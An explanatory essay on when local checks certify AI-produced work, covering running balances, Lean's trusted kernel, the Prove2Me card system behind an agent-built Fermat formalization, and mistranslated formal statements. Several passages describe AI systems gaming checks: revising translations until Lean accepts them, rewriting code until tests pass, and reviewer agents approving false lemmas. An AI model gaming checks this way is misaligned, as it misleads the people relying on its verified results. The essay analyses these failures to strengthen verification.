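# When checking the parts is enough to certify the whole of an AI-produced work

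## What it means to check a work in parts

Checking a work in parts means making a series of judgements, each based on a small portion of the work, and then drawing a conclusion about the whole. Accountants check ledgers this way, and programmers check changes to large programs this way. Whether the conclusion follows depends on the kind of work. A formal proof is written in an exact language, and each step follows a fixed rule that a program can check. If every step passes, the theorem holds. A research paper or an engineering design can still be wrong even if each page passes. Logicians and computer scientists have long studied this difference, and AI has made it a practical matter.

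AI systems now produce work faster than anyone can read it in full. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) attack the release on largely economic grounds, saying that producing an argument now costs next to nothing while human attention stays finite. Anthropic describes a similar problem in software. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) reports that code output per engineer had tripled in a year, and that many changes were skimmed when they needed a close reading. The share of proposed changes that drew substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after the company began using AI agents as reviewers. Scientific refereeing was already under strain. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) reports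 that submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, an increase that began before AI could write a paper.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, reduce the problem to two rates. A budget *B* buys *B/g* claims if each costs *g* to generate. A field with *H* hours of expert reading time can complete *H/a* audits if a competent audit of one claim takes *a* hours. AI pushes *g* towards zero without changing *H*.

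People can still judge short pieces, so the obvious response is to split the work up. Some of the reviewers surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) already do this with AI-written code, dividing a large change into smaller ones. It is less clear how much this helps. In Anthropic's figures, changes of over 1,000 lines had 7.5 issues on average and changes of under 50 lines had 0.5, so the small changes had, if anything, more faults per line. One single-line change looked routine but would have broken authentication for an entire service. Its shortness didn't make the fault easier to see, because the fault lay in how the line affected everything around it.

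### The terms

In a *local check*, the checker looks at only a small, bounded part of a work at a time. The *global claim* is what the whole work is supposed to establish or achieve. Local checks *certify* a global claim if, whenever they all pass, the claim must be true or is false only with a stated small probability.

This is a narrow sense of "certify". DeMillo and Lipton object that readers learn from machine verification only whether a proof passed, and gain no understanding of it. That is a fair description of certification. Anyone who wants to learn from a proof needs more, but someone deciding whether to rely on the result may not.

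Local checks alone are enough to establish some global claims. *What can be certified compactly?* (2022) gives an example from networks, where one can confirm that no node has more than three neighbours by checking each node separately. For most properties of interest, local checks alone are not enough, but whoever produced the work can supply a *certificate*, which is extra information that makes the work easier to check.

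A checking method is *complete* if every correct work has a form that passes. It is *sound* if no wrong work passes, or if wrong works pass only with a stated small probability. Local certification, a branch of computer science that studies networks whose nodes see only their own neighbourhood, has exact versions of both terms. Feuilloley's *Introduction to local certification* (2019) requires that a correct network have some assignment of certificates under which every node accepts. In an incorrect network, at least one node must reject, whatever the certificates. *The local complexity of certifying parity* (2026) stresses that this second condition covers certificates of any size.

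The difference between *some* certificate in one case and *every* certificate in the other is deliberate. Feuilloley suggests imagining a prover with unlimited power who assigns the certificates and tries to make the network pass whether or not it is correct. If the method is sound, this prover cannot make an incorrect network pass. So nobody has to trust the certificate, and the AI system that produced a piece of work can also write its certificate.

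Soundness covers every wrong work, including one designed to pass the check, but tests of AI reviewers usually measure something weaker. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) aims for a verifier that rejects as large a share of invalid solutions as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions it rejects under a small limit. These shares depend on which solutions the verifier is given. A verifier that rejects 99% of the invalid solutions in a test set may still pass one particular kind of mistake every time, and a system that generates thousands of solutions and keeps whatever passes will tend to select solutions with that mistake.

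### A list of 1,000 payments

Suppose a bookkeeper hands over a list of 1,000 payments with a total of 84,310.75 at the bottom. The global claim is that the total equals the sum of the payments. Reading 999 of the lines isn't enough to tell whether this is true, because the remaining amount could be whatever makes the total correct.

Now the bookkeeper adds a column with a running balance.

| Line | Payment | Running balance |
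|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120.00 | 120.00 |
| 2 | 45.50 | 165.50 |
| 3 | 310.00 | 475.50 |
| … | … | … |
| 999 | 140.00 | 84,248.50 |
| 1,000 | 62.25 | 84,310.75 |
| Total | | 84,310.75 |

If *a*ᵢ is the payment on line *i* and *b*ᵢ is the balance beside it, with *b*₀ = 0, then the local check on line *i* is whether *b*ᵢ = *b*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ, which involves three numbers. A final check compares the total with *b*₁₀₀₀. If line 1 passes, *b*₁ is the first payment. If line 2 also passes, *b*₂ is the sum of the first two payments. By the same reasoning, if all 1,000 lines pass, *b*₁₀₀₀ is the sum of all the payments, and if the final check also passes, the total is right.

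The running balance is the certificate, and a checker can safely use one supplied by a dishonest bookkeeper. Suppose the bookkeeper wants to report a total of 85,310.75, which is 1,000 too high. The balances must start at zero and end at the false total, but correct additions lead to the true one, so at least one line must be wrong. The bookkeeper can put the error in any one line or spread it over the whole list at 1.00 a line, but a check of every line will still find it. The method is therefore sound. It is also complete, since an honest bookkeeper can always work out the correct balances.

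Checking a thousand small additions takes about as much work as adding up the column, but each addition can be checked on its own. A thousand people could therefore check one each, in any order, and a failed check shows which line is wrong.

Alan Turing made the same point in a 1949 talk that Leroy (2021) reproduces in *How can we reason about software?*. Turing's example was a sum of five four-digit numbers, with the answer 26,104. Because of the carries, a checker has to go through it in one sitting. If somebody writes in the total of each column, the checker can separately check four column sums, such as 3 + 9 + 7 + 3 + 7 = 29, and one small final addition.

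Turing's subject was computer programs, and his worked example was a routine that computes factorials using only addition. He wanted the programmer to write down what should be true of the machine's memory at certain marked points. The checker then confirms, in any order, that each of these assertions leads to the next, and that the first and last agree with what the programmer claims for the whole routine. A program could pass these checks and still run for ever, so the programmer also supplies a number that decreases from each marked point to the next and reaches zero when the machine stops. The checker can then establish that the entire run ends by confirming that the number falls between neighbouring points.

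The balances, the column totals and Turing's assertions are intermediate claims that nobody needed for their own sake. Once they were added, local checks could certify a global claim that they could not certify before.

### Spot checks, tests and grades

Several familiar practices resemble local checking and give much less.

An auditor who picks 20 of the 1,000 lines at random and compares each with the line above is making a *spot check*. Each comparison is a sound local check, but the auditor leaves the other 980 lines unchecked. Spot checks work reasonably well on sloppy work with scattered errors, but badly on an error confined to one place. If the bookkeeper put the whole error in one line, the auditor has a 2% chance of picking that line. If carelessness left 100 bad lines scattered over the list, the auditor has about an 88% chance of picking at least one of them.

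A *test of the finished product* exercises the whole thing at once, but only in the cases somebody thought to try. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) notes that AI-generated code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm. Tony Hoare, who published rules for proving programs correct in 1969, concluded after working at Microsoft that tests succeed because "they test the programmer, not the program" (*Retrospective*, 2009). If so, a passed test is mainly evidence that the programmer took care with the rest of the code. That inference looks weak when the programmer is an AI system that rewrites its code until the tests pass.

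Another check is the *grade for plausibility*, an estimate of how likely a piece is to be right. Ought's *Checking reasoning steps*, part of a tutorial on building with language models, has a model grade the four steps of a school problem about sharing 96 cookies among 16 people. The model gave the steps probabilities of 0.76, 0.57, 0.51 and 0.83 of being correct, which multiply to 0.18 for the whole argument, even though all four steps were right. Grades can also be too high, because fluent prose can hide weak reasoning, as *AI for Auto-Research* points out. Since a step with a high grade can still be false, high grades on every step do not certify the conclusion.

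### Which parts to check

When a work is in a form that suits local checks, the checker still has to choose how many to carry out and on which parts.

The simplest scheme is to check every part. Strict mathematical proof works this way. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) quotes David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies this one". A checker who confirms this for every statement has confirmed the last one, which is the theorem. The running balance can be checked in the same way. The amount of checking grows with the length of the work, so software can check something like the 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes, but people can't.

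Another scheme is to check only a few parts, chosen at random. On an ordinary ledger this is the spot check, with its 2%. It becomes far stronger if the author first rewrites the work in a form where any error, however small, shows up in a large share of the places a checker might look. If half the places reveal the error, ten independent checks all miss it with probability 1 in 1,024, however long the work is. Rewriting a work this way is hard, and an ordinary running balance does not achieve it.

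A judge can also check only the part of a work that is in dispute. Suppose two bookkeepers agree on a list of 1,000 payments but disagree about the total, and each supplies a running balance. The judge compares the two balances at line 500. If they match, a disagreement begins further down, and if they differ, one begins at line 500 or above. The judge keeps halving the remaining stretch and, after at most ten comparisons, finds a line where the balances differ but the balances just above it match. Doing the addition for that line shows that at least one bookkeeper is wrong. If one bookkeeper has been honest throughout, that one wins. The method works only if the bookkeepers disagree, so it can't catch the error when both submit the same false total.

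### The claim as written

Suppose the bookkeeper leaves one payment off the list and recalculates the balances for the remaining 999. Every check passes, as it should, because the method was only meant to show that the total equals the sum of the amounts listed, and it still does. The checks don't test the separate claim that the firm paid out this much in March.

The bookkeeper could extend the written claim to cover the payments on a bank statement. The statement might be attached to the list, with each entry on the statement giving the number of the line in the list where the same payment appears. Anyone can check those references one at a time and find a bank payment missing from the list, but this check would still miss a cash payment left off it. The guarantee covers only what the written claim covers. Omissions are even harder to catch in informal work, where often nobody has written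 down what the whole must contain.

*Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) distinguishes between the *claim*, which is what an author states, the *artefact*, which is what the tool runs on, and the *verdict*, which is the tool's answer. A reliable tool gives a correct verdict on the artefact, but it can't establish whether the artefact matches the claim. If the two differ, the verdict does not apply to the claim.

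Checking in parts can shrink what people have to read. Kallel and El Louadi measured ten results that OpenAI published in August 2026 with proofs in Lean, a proof assistant (software for writing and checking formal proofs). The proofs came to 20.6 megabytes, and the statements that a person must read to know what the proofs establish came to 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. An expert still has to read those statements. Four days after the larger October release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of its results had a complete Lean proof and that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. There is reason to check, because an AI system judged only by whether Lean accepts its proof keeps revising its translation of the author's argument until Lean does, as *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* describes.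 This rewards replacing the argument as much as translating it.

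## How a formal proof turns step checks into a guarantee

In a formal proof, as in the bookkeeper's running balance, the author writes out every intermediate result. Each line is either an axiom, which everyone accepts at the start, or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Hilbert's definition, which Nesterov quotes, has one such rule, and other systems have more. However many rules there are, none can lead from true lines to a false one.

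Here is a complete formal proof that 2 + 2 = 4. Let s(x) stand for the number after x, so that 1 is short for s(0), 2 for s(1), 3 for s(2) and 4 for s(3). Two axioms describe addition, and the author may put any numbers in for x and y:

- Axiom 1: x + 0 = x
- Axiom 2: x + s(y) = s(x + y)

The only rule is that if an earlier line shows two expressions to be equal, the author may replace one with the other.

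| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 0 = 2 | Axiom 1 with x = 2 |
| 2 | 2 + s(0) = s(2 + 0) | Axiom 2 with x = 2, y = 0 |
| 3 | 2 + s(0) = s(2) | Line 2, using line 1 to replace 2 + 0 with 2 |
| 4 | 2 + s(s(0)) = s(2 + s(0)) | Axiom 2 with x = 2, y = s(0) |
| 5 | 2 + s(s(0)) = s(s(2)) | Line 4, using line 3 to replace 2 + s(0) with s(2) |

Since s(s(0)) is 2 and s(s(2)) is 4, line 5 is the theorem. To check line 5, a program reads only lines 3, 4 and 5. It has to establish only whether line 5 follows from line 3, not whether line 3 is true.

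Five such checks are enough to show that the theorem is true. If any line were false, there would be a first false line. It couldn't be an axiom, because the axioms are true, so a rule must have produced it from earlier lines. But those earlier lines would all be true, and the rules never lead from true lines to a false one. So no line is false, and the last line, which is the theorem, is true. This is an argument by induction, so it works for a proof of any length.

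A forger who wants to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 is therefore no better off than the dishonest bookkeeper, because the extra s has to come in on some line, and that line fails its check.

The argument depends heavily on each line resting only on earlier lines. Otherwise, line 3 could rest on line 5 while line 5 rested on line 3, and there might be no *first* false line. The order is easy to check in a numbered list, because each cited line only needs a smaller number than the line that cites it.

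Published proofs skip most of these small steps, and writing them all out makes a proof enormous. *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (Adams, 2016) gives figures for the proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than a grocer's pyramid of oranges. The original proof had about 300 pages of text and tens of thousands of lines of code. The formal version of the text alone takes about 1.3 billion basic steps. Only a program can check that many, which raises the question of whether the program is correct.

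### Untrusted search, trusted kernel

People don't write those steps out either. The user of a proof assistant types a high-level command, such as one for simplifying an expression, and the software expands it into hundreds or thousands of basic steps. If a bug anywhere in the long code for these commands could make the software accept a false theorem, a careful reader would have to trust the whole program. *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* reports J Moore's remark that for years the code of NQTHM, an early prover, was longer than all the proofs it had checked put together, so a sceptic would have done better to read the proofs.

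Robin Milner found a way round this in the 1970s with a proof assistant called LCF. He gave theorems their own data type, *thm*, and set up the programming language so that only a few functions, one for each basic rule, could create a value of that type. For the proof above, there would be a function for each axiom and one for replacing equals. Other code can search for a proof in any way and call these functions in any order, but a call that breaks the rule fails. These functions make up the *kernel*. A mistake outside the kernel can stop the software from finding a proof, but it can't produce a false theorem.

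Another safeguard is the *de Bruijn criterion*, named after the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn. A system meets it if it stores the complete list of basic steps, known as the proof object, in a form that a simple separate program can check. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) explains that somebody who completely distrusts the proof can write the checker themselves, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. The drawback is that proof objects take up a lot of memory. Milner's first version of LCF ran on a shared machine that could address little more than one megabyte, and they soon filled its memory. With the type *thm*, LCF could discard the steps as it went, because a value of that type could not exist unless the steps had taken place. The preface to the 1979 version, quoted in *LCF + Logical Frameworks = Isabelle (25 Years Later)* (Paulson,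 2012), describes this as an important practical gain.

Lean has both safeguards. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) lists it among the systems that follow the LCF approach, and Lean also stores its proofs so that other programs can recheck them.

Milner's design keeps bugs in search code from producing false theorems, and it guards against an AI system's mistakes in the same way. *Keel* (2026), which presents a checker for programs that run inside the Linux operating system, used Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon to develop its Lean proofs. It doesn't rely on either tool for correctness, since Lean checks every proof. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), on a hardware project, no human reviewed any of the proofs. People checked only whether each proof had passed and whether its statement was the intended one. The kernel and the statement still require some trust, because the kernel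 may have a bug and the statement may be the wrong one.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 29,511 pieces

In the arithmetic example, one program checks one list from top to bottom. Large proofs may not be checked this way, because many people or AI agents work on different parts at once and check them separately. The largest case so far is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* above 2.

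Andrew Wiles first presented a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, in the end with Richard Taylor. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents wrote a formal version in eleven days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that it contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 supporting lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean, or 10.5 million without generated boilerplate. People on the project occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. The formal proof builds on Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, which holds nearly 300,000 theorems according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

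The first attempts failed. Anthropic reports that the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab (2026) attributes the failure to the lack of a shared record of which statements depended on which. Some members of DAPLab, a Columbia University laboratory, helped build the platform that the agents moved to next.

That platform, Prove2Me, divides a proof into *cards*. Each card holds one theorem statement and, once somebody has supplied it, a proof. The proof may use the statements of other cards, called its children, even if nobody has proved them yet. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Prove2Me* with a theorem about the corners of a many-dimensional cube, whose proof uses four other cards, most of them about matrices. Lean compiles that proof using only the children's statements, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of any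 unfinished proof. Another agent can then prove one of the children without downloading the parent theorem. The platform forbids changes to a statement after submission, because otherwise an agent could alter a child that its parent already depends on.

According to Chen and colleagues, this works because a theorem is verified if all its children are. The induction argument is the same as before, with cards in place of lines. This principle lets dozens of agents work at once, each on a problem small enough to handle.

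At 10 p.m. on 17 August an agent closed the last open card, and within seconds the platform marked Fermat's Last Theorem "Proved". Someone on the team asked in the chat whether the whole theorem was now formalized. A Claude agent answered that the honest wording for now was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

This was the right answer. Lean had accepted a proof for every card, but each proof established only that the parent held if its children did. Lean had not yet checked that these conditional results together proved the theorem.

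### How every card can pass and the theorem be false

Take two cards. Card A states that 7 is even, and card B states that 8 is odd.

The proof of claim A, that 7 is even, uses claim B, that 8 is odd, and the fact that the number before an odd number is even. The proof of B uses A and the fact that the number after an even number is odd. Each proof is correct assuming the claim it uses, and Lean would accept each on its own, yet both claims are false. The induction argument fails because each proof depends on the other, so neither claim can be established first.

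An ordinary Lean session prevents two cards from relying on each other's theorems. As *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes, the kernel checks a theorem's proof and then adds the theorem to an environment that later proofs can use. Whichever card went in first would cite a theorem that wasn't there yet. Compiling the cards separately removes this ordering, so something else has to restore it.

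The remedy is to check the whole *dependency graph*, in which an arrow runs from each card to each of its children. The graph must have no circles, so no path of arrows can return to its starting card. It must also be *grounded*, meaning that every path ends at a card whose proof needs no other card. Deleting the proof of B would remove the circle, but A would still depend on an unproved claim.

A graph can meet both conditions and still contain a statement that nobody has proved. Suppose card B still states that 8 is odd, but the proof filed under it shows that *9* is odd. This proof is correct and needs no other card, so there is no circle and the path from A ends where it should. But A relies on the statement printed on card B, which remains unproved. A check of the whole therefore has to confirm that each proof establishes exactly what its card states.

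Or suppose the proof of B does match its card, but declares a new axiom, "8 is odd", and cites it. Lean lets users declare axioms, so the proof would compile. The check therefore has to limit every proof to Lean's three standard axioms, which Mathlib also uses. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Another allows choosing an object from any collection that isn't empty, and the third treats related objects as equal when a construction groups them together.

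A circular argument could also be hidden by using A in the proof of B without declaring A as a child. The graph would then show an arrow from A to B but none back, so a search for circles would find nothing. The recheck of the Fermat proof therefore required each proof to rest on the three axioms plus exactly its declared children.

Prove2Me applies several of these tests itself. It rejects a proof that doesn't match its card or that adds an axiom. It also marks a card as proved only after all its children are proved, so A and B, which depend on each other, could never be marked as proved. But part of this protection comes from the platform's record-keeping, not from Lean's kernel. A fault in those records might not show up in any single card, which was the reason for an outside recheck.

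Everyday Lean users meet a milder version of the same problem. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor puts a blue double check mark beside a theorem when the kernel accepts its proof, even if that proof depends on another theorem whose own proof is unfinished. Users can find such gaps with a command that lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or indirectly. Lean treats an unfinished proof as a special axiom, so the gap appears in the list.

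The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, finished in 2014, also had a join of this kind. Checking its roughly 23,000 inequalities took about 5,000 hours of computing, so the project split the work across some 600 parallel sessions of another proof assistant, HOL Light. The main session then accepted them all as a single axiom. Adams describes a routine meant to make this safe. It checked that the other sessions had proved the inequalities and that their definitions and axioms didn't conflict with one another or with those of the main session.

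### The recheck

The morning after the last card closed, the Fermat team recompiled all 29,511 cards from source, away from the platform. The next day they built the entire tree as one Lean project. Unlike compiling the cards separately, this build would stop if files depended on each other in a circle, because Lean has to compile a file before another can use it. The team also set the build to fail unless the final theorem depended on exactly the three standard axioms and no `sorry` appeared anywhere.

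They then ran two checkers that other people had written. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the first, comparator, takes a trusted file containing the statement, a list of permitted axioms, and a second file containing the proof. It confirmed that the statements matched and replayed the whole proof through Lean's kernel from scratch. The replay matters because Lean gives users some freedom to add results to the environment unchecked. The second checker, nanoda, is an independent version of the kernel in a different programming language, and it accepted every declaration. This is the de Bruijn criterion in practice, since a sceptic can run a checker developed independently of Anthropic and the agents.

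Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who leads a separate project to formalize the theorem, did run one. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), he reports that he compiled the code and ran comparator on it, and concludes that "it checks out". Compiling the code took nearly 20 times as long as compiling Mathlib, on a machine with 96 processor cores.

Buzzard also points out that the main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. An earlier formalization covers the smaller odd primes. In a long paper, an author might forget to mention this restriction, and a referee might not notice. In the formal proof, the final statement covers every exponent above 2, so a proof that left out 13 would not have compiled.

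### False lemmas

The agents wrote the intermediate statements themselves, and some were false. Before anyone worked on a statement, other agents usually checked whether it was true as written, which caught several mistakes. At 10:10 on the morning of the ninth day, a reviewer found a false statement. By 12:54 the agents had corrected it and proved the whole branch above it.

Reviewers also missed errors. On the last morning, an agent admitted that it had approved a false lemma. Another agent had found a counterexample by calculating a case that the reviewer had only argued about in words, before anyone had started a proof that used the lemma. That evening, about an hour and a half before the end, a reviewer was found to have approved a lemma by cancelling a multiplication from both sides of an equation where this isn't allowed. On a clock face, for example, doubling 1 o'clock and doubling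 7 o'clock both give 2 o'clock, so you can't cancel the doubling and conclude that 1 and 7 are the same hour. After a colleague objected, the reviewer rechecked the argument, found the error and decided to post a correction.

The late review was wrong, but even if nobody had objected, the agents could not have ended up with a false theorem marked as proved, provided the axioms are true and the kernel works. Under those conditions, a false lemma has no proof, so its card would have stayed open. The card above it might well have had a correct proof, perhaps a very short one, since a false assumption makes many things easy to prove. But that card would also have stayed open, as would every card that depended on it, up to the theorem. The agents could have wasted days trying to prove the lemma, or had to find another route.

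So the reviews saved effort, but the guarantee didn't depend on them. Chen and colleagues build their platform around this principle. People approve the final goal, the definitions behind it and a few milestone lemmas, and agents may add any other lemmas without approval. An agent can also close a card whose statement is false by proving the negation. In the project on many-dimensional cubes, one agent based a proof on a lemma that a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected version completed that branch.

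Informal mathematics has no such protection. If referees miss a false lemma in a paper, a journal can publish it along with every result that depends on it.

### Correct, and close to unreadable

About two weeks after the run, Claude was asked to compare its work with the Imperial College project, where people write and review each addition. Anthropic published its answers, which list many faults. About two in five of the theorem statements in the proof files repeat, word for word, a statement in another proof file. About a fifth of the lines are exact copies of lines elsewhere in the source tree, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files.

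Much of this follows from how the agents divided the work. Each agent proved its card in isolation, so they could work in parallel but kept rebuilding the same small tools. Isolation also makes the files fragile. Nearly a third of the text, by size, consists of generated preambles that keep each proof's context fixed. When the team moved to a newer version of Lean and a matching Mathlib, 7,620 of the 29,511 proof files changed, and 5,672 of them needed individual repair.

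The proof is also very hard to read as mathematics. The helper lemmas have machine-made names, and there are no comments because the team removed the agents' notes, which mixed mathematics with bookkeeping, before release. Some results are labelled with the names of Mazur, Ribet and Wiles, but they are restricted versions that cover only what this argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as the general theorems. These restrictions don't weaken the final result, because the same build derives Mathlib's own statement of Fermat's Last Theorem from it.

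Buzzard was already 99.9% sure that the proof was right and thinks the work adds essentially nothing to mathematics itself. Buzzard still intends to produce a document that lets people explore the modern version of the proof, which Anthropic seems unlikely to do. Lean's checks could not provide this, because its kernel accepts any proof whose steps are all valid, even one that contains three hundred copies of the same lemma or that no one can follow.

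## What a machine-checked proof still leaves to trust

Lean's kernel accepted the Fermat proof, including the duplicates, because every step follows from earlier ones. Anyone who relies on the result still has to trust the formal statement and the kernel. If the theorem is about a program, they also have to trust that whatever it runs on behaves as the proof assumes.

### Statements that are too strong or too weak

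In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, who recompiled the Fermat proof, shows how easily a statement can go wrong. His example is a short Lean definition which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ is different from *c*ⁿ for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* ≥ 3. It looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition, since writing down a false statement is not an error in Lean.

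This mistake would do little harm beyond wasting time, because a false statement has no proof. A translation that makes the statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the weaker statement may have a proof. Lean will accept that proof, and readers will credit the author with the stronger result.

Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately mistranslated Goldbach's conjecture into Lean. The conjecture, still unproved when Karazoupis chose it, is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The Lean version instead requires that subtracting the even number from the sum of two primes gives 0. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 3 + 3 − 20 equals 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the requirement for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. An online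 version of comparator ran six kernels on the proof, and all six accepted it. They were right to, because the formal statement is true, but running more kernels would not have revealed that it isn't Goldbach's conjecture.

The formal statement can differ from the advertised result even when nobody intends to deceive. OpenAI released 722 papers in October, with Lean code for about 290 results. Buzzard found that in around 38 of these, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code in these cases covered the main theorem. It released the code as an accompaniment to the papers, and Buzzard's impression is that some formalizations were unfinished at release. Still, a reader who saw "with Lean code" beside the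 title could easily have assumed that Lean had checked the main theorem.

An expert can spot the zero in the Fermat example at a glance. Other statements rest on so many definitions that reading them takes a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the theorem that classifies all finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of finite groups, somewhat as primes are the building blocks of whole numbers. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that determine what the theorem means, including definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptions that belong to no general family. Buzzard has not yet met anyone who claims to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully. He writes in his Xena post that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right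 is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

A successful proof of the classification rules out only some errors in its definitions. If a definition described the wrong group, the real group would be missing from the list, the classification would be false, and no proof of it could exist. But if a definition were so loose that many unrelated groups fitted it, the theorem would be easier to prove, and a successful proof would not reveal the error.

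### An audit of five benchmarks

Benchmarks show how often such slips happen when people or AI systems translate problems in bulk. A benchmark for AI provers is a set of problems written as Lean statements, and a prover's score is the share it proves. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) reports 4,833 findings from automatic checks on five widely used benchmarks and their modified copies, about 10,000 problems in total.

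Most of these findings are only warnings. A typical one flags a division where nothing rules out a zero denominator, which matters because Lean defines 2/0 as 0. For 398 of the findings, a machine-checked demonstration shows that something is wrong. Half of those, 199, come from one version of one benchmark, which declared problems as axioms, so a prover could "solve" a problem by citing it. Neither the total number of findings nor the 398 is an error rate, because the count includes several copies of the same benchmarks.

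One of the audit's examples is a textbook exercise with a missing hypothesis. Given a linear map *T* on a vector space *V*, the student must find a subspace *U* that *T* maps onto the whole range of *T* and that contains no nonzero vector that *T* sends to zero. The textbook assumes that *V* is finite-dimensional, but the Lean version doesn't. The result holds without this assumption if one accepts the axiom of choice, which is among Lean's three standard axioms, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues say the assumption is needed. The omission therefore produced a true and more general theorem, but it is still a defect in a benchmark meant to reproduce the exercise. The auditors' misjudgement of its effect suggests how hard these judgements are, even for people who set out to make them.

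Another example is *vacuous*, meaning that its assumptions can never all hold. The problem concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence, which is the shortest shift that leaves it unchanged. The translation expressed "smallest" as an assumption that no smaller shift leaves the sequence unchanged. But a shift of 0 is smaller and leaves every sequence unchanged, so no repeating sequence could satisfy the assumption. Any conclusion follows from an impossible assumption, so a prover could have proved the stated answer, or any other, in a couple of lines.

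Errors like these can make provers' scores too low or too high. The auditors ran two AI provers on 20 problems that had certified defects and were unprovable as written, and neither solved any. After the auditors corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. Elsewhere, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the provers' scores.

AI systems could check the statements instead. On a test set of 92 problems with known errors, GPT-5.2, now an old model, caught 91% of the errors, but about three in four of its alarms were false. A newer model would probably do better, but its approval would still be a judgment of plausibility, not a guarantee. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* points out that two systems that misread a claim in the same way will agree, so agreement among several AI reviewers adds less assurance than it seems to.

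The same work proposes a more mechanical test: changing one hypothesis or number at a time and rerunning the check. If a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem still passed the check after someone lowered the smallest exponent from 3 to 2, the statement would have to be wrong, because 3² + 4² = 5². A statement can pass this test and still be wrong in some other way.

### When later use exposes the mistake

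A reasonable reply is that mathematicians usually prove a lemma to use it in the next proof, where a misstated lemma won't work.

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes a machine-checked proof of the wrong statement. In January 2026, a project to formalize the prime number theorem and related results needed a certain inequality. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's proving system, proved the Lean version very quickly, but a contributor then noticed that the Lean statement was wrong. One term was meant to be *n* to the power 3/2, but the translation used division of natural numbers, which discards remainders, so 3/2 became 1 and the term became *n*. Terence Tao takes the blame for not carefully reviewing an AI assistant's translation, which had compiled and "looked" right.

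Tao also thinks the project would have found the error eventually. Somebody would have tried to apply the lemma where the argument needed the real inequality, and Lean would have rejected the attempt. The Fermat project had the same protection against its false lemmas. A misstated lemma doesn't affect the final result if it is true and the later proofs work with it as stated.

Tao's reply requires the final theorems to be stated correctly. Nothing in the project uses the final theorem, so no later step can fail if it is misstated. This makes the reply much weaker for a release of hundreds of separate results, or for a benchmark, where each problem is its own final theorem. The reply also fails when the mistake is in a definition that every lemma shares with the final theorem, because the lemmas will still fit together even though they are all about the wrong object.

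The Lean version of Erdős problem 124 had no later use. It was weaker than the question Paul Erdős had meant to ask, and Harmonic's AI prover, Aristotle, solved it. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, nobody had noticed the difference until the system returned a trivial proof. The ease of the proof was the warning, and a person who proves a lemma in a day after expecting it to take a month will usually wonder why. Tao worries that automated tools may not flag such surprises, so that a project that hands them its lemmas loses an informal check it never had to think about before.

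### A true theorem with a different argument

Even when the formal statement is exactly right, readers may believe that Lean has checked more than it has. A mathematics paper contains an argument as well as a theorem, and other mathematicians reuse its lemmas. An AI system that translates the paper may prove the theorem in another way, so the paper's own argument and lemmas may remain unchecked.

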